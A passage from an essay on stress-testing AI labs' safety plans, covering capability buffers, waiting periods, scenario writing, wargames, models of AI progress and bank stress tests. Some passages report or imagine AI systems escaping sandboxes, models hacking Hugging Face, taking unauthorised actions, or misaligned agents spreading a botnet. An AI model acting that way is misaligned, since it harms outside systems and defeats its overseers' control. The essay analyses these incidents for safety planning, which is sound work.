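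Other measures have moved more smoothly. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* summarises Anthropic's figures on the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can reliably complete alone. That length rose from four minutes for Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. As measured in March 2025, it was doubling every seven months, and Anthropic now puts it closer to every four. A trend like this gives some warning, but less when the pace quickens. If a lab's danger level were two doublings away, the lab would have had 14 months at the old pace and would have about eight at the new one.

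### From a test score to a danger

A jump in a public test score does not show that models have improved as much at designing a pathogen or sabotaging safety research. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) draws on the International AI Safety Report and describes progress as rapid but uneven. Leading systems do very well in difficult fields but still fail at some simpler things, such as certain kinds of counting or recovering from errors in a long task. Xavier concludes that officials should not treat an excellent benchmark score as proof of reliability.

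That is good advice for a ministry buying software, but it is less reassuring for a safety team, because an attacker may not need reliability. A model that succeeds two times in five would frustrate an employer but might be good enough for a criminal who can check the result and try again. This point weakens as attacks get longer and less tolerant of mistakes, since the attacker may not find out which step failed.

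A low score doesn't prove that a model is safe either, because a better test setup might raise it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, 30 points more than with the standard one. So part of an apparent jump in capability can come from better tools around an existing model. A company that tests with a poor setup has a smaller buffer than it thinks. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought it unlikely that it had greatly underestimated the model's capabilities.

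The two tests do show that a model's ability at a whole class of tasks can go from negligible to considerable within a year or less. Dangerous projects also tend to consist of many steps that all have to work, so it would be unwise to assume that a model's ability to carry them out can't jump in the same way. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its sabotage analysis. Propensities are a model's tendencies, and a test of ability could miss a sudden change in them altogether.

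### Growth, jumps and the buffer

The example lab's plan holds if its buffer is at least as large as the monthly growth times the number of months installation takes, plus any jump. Faster installation reduces the growth the buffer must cover but not the jump, so the lab needs different remedies for the two. The table compares the 30-point and 60-point buffers, with and without the preparation that cuts installation from four months to two.

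| Plan | Fastest growth it survives with no jump | Largest jump it survives if growth is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30-point buffer | 7.5 a month | 10 |
| 30-point buffer with preparation | 15 a month | 20 |
| 60-point buffer | 15 a month | 40 |
| 60-point buffer with preparation | 30 a month | 50 |

Preparation that halves the installation time protects against growth exactly as well as doubling the buffer does, and it costs the lab 1 instead of 3. It helps much less against a jump, because it lets the 30-point plan survive only another 10 points, while doubling the buffer adds 30. Even if the engineers could install the safeguard in a single day, a 30-point buffer would fail against a 35-point jump, because the model would be past the danger level before anyone had a reason to start the installation.

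The lab can avoid this only by setting a lower trigger, which widens the buffer, or by having the safeguard in place already, as the Dutch build flood defences before a storm. With the safeguard in place, the size of the jump no longer matters as long as the safeguard is strong enough for the more capable model.

The condition also assumes that the lab notices at once when a model passes the trigger. In practice it finds out at the next test, and in the worst case the model passes the trigger just after the last one. The requirement then becomes

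buffer ≥ growth per month × (months between tests + months to install) + any jump

With growth of 5 and a four-month installation, a lab that tests every six months needs 50 points, one that tests every three months needs 35, and one that tests monthly needs 25. Like faster installation, more frequent testing helps against growth, but it does nothing about a jump between one model and the next.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

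Anthropic's policy once included a numerical buffer. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to detect warning signs before a model needed stronger protection, and to pause training before a model's capabilities exceeded the containment measures in place. The policy called for tests that would detect those signs while a model was still about a sixfold scale-up short of the threshold.

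One can estimate how much time that would provide from a later example. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and training methods become three times as efficient, so "effective" scale rises ninefold. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts just under ten months. If progress is twice as fast, the buffer lasts just under five. Anthropic hasn't published how long its next set of safeguards would take to install, so outsiders can't tell whether ten months would be enough.

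Predicting ability from scale was harder. A company may know that its next model will use six times the effective computing power and still not know what the model will be able to do. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain around the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought the danger was small for the time being, since capabilities were then improving more smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

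The new version of the policy dropped the number and asked for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. It also called for a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training, instead of three, or after a fourfold rise in effective computing power. Anthropic explained that the three-month interval had forced its teams to test often when thorough testing would have been better.

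Both changes are understandable, because a precise buffer based on a bad conversion would have given false comfort, and a hurried test can miss what a model can do. But a company that cannot predict the effect of the next scale-up has reason to keep a wider buffer, and an informal estimate is easier to shrink when the buffer becomes inconvenient. Xavier also observes that recent gains have come partly from training after the main run and from letting models compute for longer on each question, which is another reason not to measure the buffer only in training scale.

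### A trigger based on speed

Anthropic's current threshold for automated research works more like one of Haasnoot's signposts. Its models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. To meet the acceleration test, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause and that the trend will lead to still greater acceleration. Because progress multiplies, doubling the rate in the footnote's example turns a 9-fold yearly rise into an 81-fold one.

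A trigger of this kind is useful because the speed of progress determines how long every other buffer lasts. If growth at the example lab doubles from 5 points a month to 10, the 30-point buffer lasts three months instead of six, which is less than the four months the safeguard takes. The lab should respond by recalculating all its buffers, whatever else it does.

For that purpose, though, the clause about automation is too narrow. If a company doubled its rate of progress by buying more chips or hiring more people, its buffers would run out just as quickly, but it would not have crossed the threshold. The narrowness isn't a mistake, because Anthropic wrote the clause to detect AI that speeds up its own development. The threshold also concerns capabilities in the aggregate, so it could miss a jump in one dangerous skill that barely changed the overall rate.

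Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and has revised the definition twice since February. In April it clarified that the threshold meant twice the progress, not twice the productivity of its researchers. In July it added that a constant or slowing overall rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The speed-up is also hard to measure, and the range of METR's recent estimate for Anthropic was too wide to show whether the company had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's November determination looked ahead to future models, so it at least avoided waiting for the doubling to finish.

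### Waiting periods

Haasnoot and her colleagues had to take the pace of climate change as given, but an AI developer decides when to start training its next model and when to use it, so it can gain some of the time it needs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its October roadmap that policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to cover the speed of development.

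*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), argues that AI companies should slow down enough to get through the present stage safely, although Amodei still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve later models' capabilities (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could increase substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

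A waiting period gives the company time after a jump, even if the buffer gave it none beforehand. Suppose a 35-point jump takes the example lab's model past the danger level, and the lab leaves the model unused while it installs the safeguard. Installation takes about 120 days, so 14 days would cover roughly an eighth of the work and 90 days would cover three quarters. With preparation, installation takes about 60 days, and the shorter legal wait would be just enough. By then the engineers would also know how capable the model was, which they could only guess when they set the buffer.

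Anthropic's version is narrower. It covers the use of a model for capabilities research, so it slows the loop in which one model helps to build the next. If that loop took four months, 14 days would lengthen it by about 12 percent and 90 days by 75 percent. But a thief could still copy the model's weights (the files that contain the trained system) during the wait, because they exist from the day training ends. Lifland welcomes the experiment, partly as practice, but thinks even 60 to 90 days is too short.

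Anthropic's other measure was to delay the start of pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay was mainly to improve the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

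Lifland's modelling suggests that this delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only a few days, since other research carries on. That is a fair criticism of the delay as a way to slow capabilities. As a way to cope with jumps, it should be judged mostly by whether the security work is finished before the new weights exist, and the company is right to do that work first. Lotz reports that Anthropic would postpone training again if necessary. Starting training only once safeguards are finished protects better than a fixed delay of any length, provided somebody checks that they are finished.

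### Keeping the scenarios current

Xavier recommends that public bodies review their AI rules on a fixed cycle, such as every quarter or half-year, which is also how often Anthropic publishes its risk reports. At a growth rate of 5 points a month, the example lab's models gain 30 points in half a year, enough to use up its whole middle buffer. The lab therefore also needs reviews triggered by events. Anthropic already promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has analysed publicly. Amodei would go further and require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. The start of training is the better time for a stress test because it comes before the jump.

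Probability weighting suffers most from fast change. The lab's staff gave a jump a probability of 5 or 10 percent, and one surprising model could show that both figures were badly wrong. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts of automated research lasted less than three months. If the lab waited three months for better odds under fast growth, it would use up 15 points of buffer. The lab would also have to update its probabilities with every major model, perhaps more often. The break-even odds last longer because they depend on the cost of the precaution and the size of the harm. While those stay the same, the lab's threshold stays at 15 percent, and the staff need to revisit the decision only when new evidence might move their estimate across it.

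A worst-case test doesn't require an estimate of when a jump will come, so it suits decisions about what must be in place before training starts. It doesn't cover jumps larger than the largest on the list. The example lab's list stops at 35 points, and a lab that had seen ARC-AGI-3 scores rise by 70 points in eight months would have trouble defending that limit. The lab should revisit the list whenever models gain more between two tests than its worst scenario allows. But if it keeps raising the limit, it will reach a jump for which all of its plans fail, and the cheapest plan will again be the maximin choice.

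The results of a vulnerability search go out of date more slowly, because a new forecast doesn't change which combinations of growth, installation time and jump defeat the 30-point plan. The lab can use the same three quantities as signposts: the monthly growth in scores, the time its engineers took to install the last safeguard, and the largest rise from one model to the next. It has to repeat the search if one of these leaves the range it tested (for example, if growth reaches 9 points a month), if it changes the safeguard, or if it learns that the danger level is lower than it thought. The search still can't find failures that arise from an ability the lab doesn't measure.

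Planning for jumps has a downside if none arrives. Xavier notes that the OECD, in its scenarios for AI up to 2030, found too little evidence to rule out anything from a plateau to an acceleration. If progress plateaued, a lab with a 60-point buffer might hold back harmless models for years. Safeguards that the lab needs anyway, such as better security for its weights, would lose much less of their value than the buffer would. It therefore makes sense to build those safeguards first and to keep very wide buffers for dangers that nobody yet has a safeguard against.

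## Testing a plan without a trusted simulation model

The example lab could search a hundred cases because it had reduced its plan to one formula with three unknowns: growth, installation time and the size of a jump. The formula leaves out human behavior by assuming that managers start the installation as soon as a model passes the trigger, that no competitor tempts them to wait, and that nobody steals the model in the meantime. To search for cases where those assumptions fail, the lab would need a simulation of how companies, governments and AI systems respond to one another, and no such simulation is as trusted as river models are.

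### Why rivers are easier

A reservoir simulation starts from a rule that nobody disputes. Leaving out minor losses, it is

water at the end of the month = water at the start + inflow − releases − evaporation

Engineers can run a simulation model of a dam on river flows from past decades and compare the calculated water levels with the measured ones. They also know how the dam's operators will behave, because the operators follow written rules.

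Competition between AI developers follows no fixed rule. A company can rewrite its safety plan, as Anthropic has done several times this year. The only history to learn from is short and contains no crisis involving AI far more capable than today's. A modeller could fit a simulation to the last five years but would have no other period to check it against. The modeller would also have to simulate the AI systems themselves.

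Experts disagree even about the broad outline. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who expect human-level AI soon are relaxed about it because they expect it to change the physical world slowly. To make the disagreement concrete, Cotra suggests asking how many years of progress, at the old pace, fields such as batteries and robotics would make in one calendar year if AI could do all their intellectual work. Someone who answers two and someone who answers fifty would build very different simulations, and no existing record could show which was better.

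### Writing the story out

One substitute is to write down, step by step, how events might unfold. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) recommends this as a test for policy proposals. The person proposing a policy tries to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, repeatedly asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a country in the scenario keeps a treaty it would gain by breaking, the writer has to explain why or change the scenario.

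The AI Futures Project applies this to legal liability, the proposal that AI companies should pay for the harm their models cause. In its scenario, set in 2027, a leading American company uses an AI system internally to speed up its research fiftyfold, without knowing whether the system shares its aims. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company can keep using the system and risk losing control of it, or shut it down and lose its lead. Liability may have prevented some risky product releases earlier, but it helps little with this choice.

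Supporters of liability could reply that they were concerned with a different danger, such as criminals misusing a public model, or that they never meant liability to solve the whole problem. The AI Futures Project accepts both replies. It suggests that supporters write a scenario in which their policy matters, then ask how much they had to change the most likely course of events to make it matter.

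The group also caught a mistake in its own work. Its writers wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either could fully automate programming, but then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet. They added a crash programme to develop it to an earlier part of the story, which changed what they wanted governments to do first. They later published the full story as *AI 2040*. It describes humanity delaying superintelligence until 2040 and has supplements on its assumptions and on rival plans.

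The example lab could test its 60-point buffer in the same way. In one scenario, its model passes the trigger and the engineers start a four-month installation. A competitor two months behind then releases a similar model. The lab's largest customer threatens to leave, and a manager proposes running the test again with stricter scoring, which would put the model back below the trigger. The lab's search of 100 cases could not have found this failure, because its formula has no term for a manager who changes the test. Once someone has thought of the failure, the remedy is fairly simple. The lab can set the scoring rules in advance and have someone outside the product team apply them.

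The AI Futures Project acknowledges four drawbacks to writing scenarios as stories. Readers may argue about incidental details, since a story doesn't show which parts matter or how confident the writer is in each. A story also takes longer to read than a list of principles. Writers can become more confident just because they have been concrete, while remaining confused about the parts they skipped. The fourth drawback, which the group thinks may be the biggest, is anchoring on one story. Even a forecaster's best guess may be unlikely, and people tend to rate events they can easily imagine as more probable. The group's answer is to write many scenarios with different starting conditions and to prefer policies that would also work in other plausible worlds.

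That answer helps, but the same few writers may make the same assumption in every story. A commenter on the post also objects to the equilibrium test, arguing that some leaders act from pride or on a whim. The AI Futures Project allows for irrational behaviour as long as the writer gives reasons for it. But writers may be poor at guessing what a frightened official would do, so it may be better to ask some officials.

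### Playing it out

RAND tests plans without a trusted simulation model in its "Day After AGI" exercises. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at any intellectual task.) In each exercise, ten to sixteen people spend two hours responding to a fictional AI crisis, which usually gets worse halfway through. By October 2025, RAND had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling over 1,400 hours of play across all participants. Girven, a member of the RAND team, describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

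Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. They chose it because people often name AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control over AI as major risks to national security, and because a rogue AI would have to act through computer systems, at least at first. They acknowledge that it is unclear how control would be lost, but they thought the possible harm was large enough to justify the exercise. This is worst-case reasoning, so their choice is not evidence that the scenario is likely.

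The players took the roles of the US president's senior security advisers. In the first half, an attack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players found that the best responses were incompatible. They wanted to respond assertively if China was responsible, to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan, but they needed China's rapid help to lock down networks if the culprit was a rogue AI. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide. A government that had spent that week mobilising against China would be badly placed to ask for its help.

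All four groups also doubted that the United States could shut down vulnerable systems on a large scale. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, or how the government would coordinate with the companies that built and ran them. But they found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as stronger defences for critical infrastructure and military communications. These measures are robust in the sense that water planners use, and the groups found them without a simulation.

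*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a different scenario, which was run ten times with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, a pandemic follows, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants asked most urgently for better biological surveillance and early warning. Their other recommendations depended on judgements such as whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

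Robot Insurgency does not show that a real government would fail to organise a shutdown every time. Even if the four runs had been a fair sample, groups with only an even chance of raising the problem would all raise it about one time in sixteen. The runs were not a fair sample, because RAND invited the players, 33 of the 50 were analysts rather than current or former officials, and the team made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion. The scenario also directed the players' attention to shutting down digital systems, so it is unsurprising that every group discussed the difficulty. Above all, the attack happens in every run because the designers wrote it in, so more runs would not show how often such attacks occur.

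The exercises are also limited as tests of safety plans because they start after the developer's precautions have failed, so they test the government's response. A developer could run its own exercise that starts when a model reaches a trigger. Its executives would play themselves, and a competitor's release would be announced partway through. If the executives decided to rerun the test until the model passed, the lab would know that the story about its manager was plausible.

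### Modelling the pace of AI

A few researchers have built numerical models of AI progress, which can at least be run thousands of times. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes one built by the AI Futures Project. The model extrapolates the length of programming tasks that AI can complete to estimate when AI could replace a company's programmers. It then simulates how research speeds up as AI automates programming and later gets better at choosing experiments. The outcome depends heavily on how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows research, and on whether AI gets better at research faster than new ideas become harder to find.

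Some of the numbers in the model come from data, but the modellers call the rest "intuitive guesses". In December 2025 they reported that improvements to the model had moved their median date for fully automated programming by about three to five years, more than new evidence had. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that their original starting point had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what length of task corresponds to replacing a programmer, and people who disagree about the shape of the trend can get vastly different predictions. They have since added two other methods, one based on AI's effect on programmers' speed and the other on AI companies' revenue.

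Lifland used the group's modelling to estimate how much Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

The main assumption behind the figure is that other research and development continues. In most of the group's simulations, better software accounts for most of the progress towards AGI, and researchers can go on improving software while a training run waits. A rough formula shows how much this matters:

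delay to dangerous capabilities = length of the pause × share of progress that stops

A 42-day pause would delay progress by two to three days if only about 5 to 7 percent of progress stopped. If a quarter stopped, the delay would be ten or eleven days, and if all of it stopped, six weeks. The formula ignores that lost progress can slow later research. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post about the announcement, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. The full set of measures may therefore gain more time than the delay in pretraining alone.

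*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simpler model, in which halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth rate of the task length that AI can manage. Computing power matters much more in that model than in one where software can improve quickly without more of it. Someone testing a plan that restricts computing power should therefore try both models, because the choice between them could matter more than any number in either.

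When two analyses use the same model, their agreement is weak evidence that the results are right, because both would share any mistake in the model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model. They found that making companies wait 60 days before using each new AI model for research would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates from the same model are similar, at about three and a half to five months for waits of 60 to 90 days, although they are for a somewhat earlier milestone.

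The model may be more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that letting companies use at most 15 percent of their computing power for capabilities research would postpone an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. The estimate for a single six-week delay is three days. Larsen and Dean are not very confident in any detail of their proposal, but even if both estimates were wrong by a factor of five, the cap would probably still postpone the explosion for longer.

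### Searching a model of AI progress

These estimates are medians or single figures for how much time a policy gains in a typical run, so they don't show when a policy would fail. Lifland and colleagues already run their model with many different values, and anyone can change the assumptions on its website. An analyst could sort the runs by whether the policy gains enough time, then apply scenario discovery to those where it doesn't.

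A toy version with invented numbers shows what a search could add. Suppose each new model has to wait 60 days before researchers may use it, and the lab needs at least 90 extra days to finish its safeguards. Ignoring any feedback from one model to the next,

days gained = new models before the danger × 60 × share of research speed lost while waiting

| New models before the danger | 25% of speed lost | 50% lost | 100% lost |
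|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| 4 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
| 6 | 90 | 180 | 360 |

The policy fails in six of the twelve cases, even though the average gain is 114 days. If the danger is only one model away, the policy fails no matter how much the wait slows research. A lab that suspects it is in that case can't rely on the wait, whatever odds its staff put on the other cases.

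Even a very good model of AI progress would cover only part of a safety plan. It could help the lab estimate growth, and so how long a buffer lasts, but it would leave out theft, mistakes by tired engineers, and managers under pressure from customers.

### Learning from incidents

Incident records do contain such people, and the failures they describe happened. Some of the 2026 cases would have seemed contrived in a written scenario. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and noticed only after the models had hacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. A developer could take at least two stress scenarios from this. In one, models in training find a way to communicate. In another, a test that staff believe is sealed reaches real computers.

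Incidents can also provide numbers for a plan. Anthropic paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it runs models. It also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. The pause gives some evidence of how long installation takes, which the example lab had to guess. But this evidence comes from an emergency, and a company that had to make two such repairs at once might not find another 150 engineers.

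A planner can make a past incident more severe by changing one condition and keeping the rest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did this with the Hugging Face case. In a passage quoted by Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he imagines a group of AI agents that is just as misaligned but more capable. He worries that in six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The misalignment in this scenario has already occurred, so a sceptic can dispute only the rise in capability. Once the scenario is set, the right question is whether the proposed measures would deal with the danger, and Downes doubts that Amodei's would.

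The records still under-represent new kinds of failure. A model can't fail in a way that requires an ability it lacks, so last year's incidents don't include failures that only newer models are capable of. Companies also record only what they notice. Suppose a lab notices every failure that damages an outside company but only one in four of those that stay inside its own systems. If it records ten of the first kind and five of the second, internal failures look half as common, even though about twenty of them probably occurred.

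### What incident rules miss

Incident-reporting rules can create further gaps. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tested them on ten cases. For each case, they asked whether the criteria would have flagged it, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then changed one fact after another to see when the result would change. Under the criteria, five cases required escalation, two required a lesser alert, and three were discarded.

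The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a state-backed group's use of Claude for cyber-espionage. They worked less well for harm that accumulates. At its peak, the image generator of the AI model Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Gomez and colleagues think a single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, and the whole pattern 4 or 5. But they report that the case did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm, so the decision to escalate it seems to have depended partly on their judgement.

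Gomez and colleagues find similar weaknesses in existing law. As they read California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then it may be too late to act, and the developer may never see the harm. The World Health Organization, by contrast, requires countries to report any case of smallpox. The researchers also note that developers, who are usually the first to see a danger, have the least incentive to report it.

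In one of the discarded cases, OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities before that user carried out a school shooting. The criteria exclude the case because AI did not cause the attack. That may be reasonable for deciding when governments should coordinate, but a planner looking for ways a response can fail would want to include cases like this, where a warning arrives and nobody acts on it in time.

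Ten cases are too few to show how often the criteria fail, as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge, and other assessors might have judged some of them differently. A developer can still use the method with little effort. For each incident that a competitor publishes, it could work out which of its own commitments would have applied, and on what day.

### Possible, common or fixed

A developer that finds a weakness in its plan will want to know whether the failure could really happen, how common it is likely to be, and whether a proposed fix would work. The substitutes for a trusted simulation model differ in how much they help answer these questions.

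| Method | Is the failure possible? | Is it common? | Does the fix work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenario | Plausibly, if critics can't break a step | No evidence | Can expose a fix that misses the problem |
| Exercise | People can make this mistake in this situation | No evidence | Shows whether people would use the fix |
| Numerical model | Yes, if the model's assumptions hold | Only as a share of runs | Can rank fixes that affect the pace of progress |
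| Incident records | Yes, it has happened | At least as common as recorded | Some evidence, if the failure stops recurring |

The middle column is the weakest, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to weight scenarios by probability. It matters less for finding vulnerabilities, because a developer can start repairing one once it knows that the failure is possible and the repair is cheap.

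The last column is nearly as weak, but a developer can improve it by testing parts of the plan. The example lab could announce that a model had passed the trigger, when none had, and time how long its engineers took to install the safeguard. If the drill took seven months, then regardless of what anyone thought of the scenarios, a 30-point buffer would be too small at a growth rate of 5 points a month.

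## Who should choose the scenarios

If the lab chooses the conditions its whole plan must survive, it can pick ones it already knows the plan will pass. The plan with the 30-point buffer survives 42 of the 100 cases in the lab's search, and there are 111,930 ways to choose four cases from those 42. The lab could use any of those sets and truthfully announce that its plan had passed every test. If an outsider drew four of the 100 cases at random, the plan would pass all four only about 3 percent of the time.

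The lab's staff could, without being dishonest, choose scenarios that make its safety plan look better than it is, because people tend to think first of the difficulties they have prepared for. A regulator has less at stake but may know too little about the lab to find its weak points. It may also test for the last crisis, much as Britain prepared for influenza before Covid-19.

### The case for each chooser

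Developers know things about their plans that outsiders don't, such as how many engineers could install a safeguard and what the next model will probably be able to do. They also have reasons to keep some of this private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles to guide outside assessors, and wants time to fix problems before the assessors publish. The delay is sensible if criminals could exploit a weakness, but a company that names the areas also decides what to leave out.

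Supporters of outside evaluators reply that an outsider can get the same knowledge by working inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use. An evaluator who works with several companies could also test at one for a failure seen at another, as far as confidentiality allows.

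The main argument for having government choose the scenarios is that it can compel a company to take a test and answers to the public, who would suffer the harm. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. Banks can't dismiss their government supervisors. Officials may also be better placed to settle which evaluators count as neutral, which people already dispute. According to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

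An independent panel could, in principle, have expertise without ties to AI developers or the government of the day. But there may not be enough qualified people who have never worked for a developer and don't hope to work for one.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to talk of auditing, whoever does it. Companies don't make standardised claims about loss of control that an auditor could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine its overseers. These gaps are a good reason not to expect a simple pass or fail, but they are a weaker objection to outsiders proposing scenarios, since a company can work through a scenario without first agreeing on a standard.

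### How the Federal Reserve tests banks

Bank regulators have much more experience with this problem. In early 2009, during the financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve and other regulators estimated how the 19 largest American banking groups would cope with a deeper recession. They found that ten needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors and lenders lose anything. Congress made such tests a regular requirement in 2010.

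Each year the Fed's staff design a hypothetical recession, with quarterly figures for variables such as unemployment, house prices and interest rates. The 2026 test covers 32 large banks. In the scenario, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices fall by 39 percent, according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The Fed then estimates each bank's losses with its own models, so the banks choose neither the scenario nor the models.

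The result helps to determine how much capital the bank must hold:

stress capital buffer = fall in the capital ratio during the scenario + four quarters of planned dividends

with a minimum of 2.5 percent. The capital ratio is the bank's capital divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. If the ratio falls from 12 to 9 percent and the planned dividends come to 0.5 percent, the buffer is 3.5 percent, on top of an ordinary minimum of 4.5 percent. A harsher scenario therefore costs the bank's shareholders money, which gives them a strong reason to argue about it.

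The Fed limits its own discretion with a published rule. Unemployment in the scenario normally rises by 3 to 5 points, or to at least 10 percent if that is higher. The 10 percent floor makes the scenario harsher when unemployment is low and banks may be getting careless. A regulator could write a similar rule for AI, such as requiring every plan to survive a jump as large as the biggest one between two successive models in the past three years.

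The Fed has also shown how a regulator can test for a repeat of the last crisis. Its main scenario usually resembles 2008, with a deep recession and collapsing property prices. Silicon Valley Bank, however, failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. In the preceding years, the Fed's main scenarios had short-term rates falling or staying near zero. The bank was not yet subject to the test, but those scenarios would have missed the danger from rising rates. The Fed has since run some exploratory scenarios with other shocks, though they did not affect capital requirements.

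### Starting from failure

A reverse stress test might have helped Silicon Valley Bank. In such a test, a bank's staff suppose the bank has failed and work backwards to find what could have caused it. British regulators have required banks to do this since 2010. Silicon Valley Bank's staff might have started from a run by depositors and asked what would make so many customers leave at once. The customers were mostly technology companies that talked to one another and held far more than the insured limit, so one rumour about losses on bonds could have been enough.

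The method resembles vulnerability discovery, but it usually starts from one catastrophic failure and produces only a few stories. It takes less work and doesn't require a simulation, so a safety team could do it in an afternoon.

Reverse stress testing also gives a company less room to choose an easy scenario, because every scenario has to end in failure, but the company can still choose a far-fetched one. The example lab could report that its 60-point buffer fails if models gain 5 points a month, installation takes eight months and a 40-point jump arrives, which would require 80 points. Those conditions sound reassuringly extreme, but in the same search the buffer also fails with growth of 4 points a month, an eight-month installation and a 30-point jump, which require 62 points. A regulator should therefore ask for the mildest conditions that defeat the plan, and have someone else look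 for milder ones.

### Secret or published tests

The Fed used to publish its scenarios in February, with only partial descriptions of its models. The test started from each bank's accounts at the end of December, so banks saw the scenario too late to sell the assets that would do badly in it.

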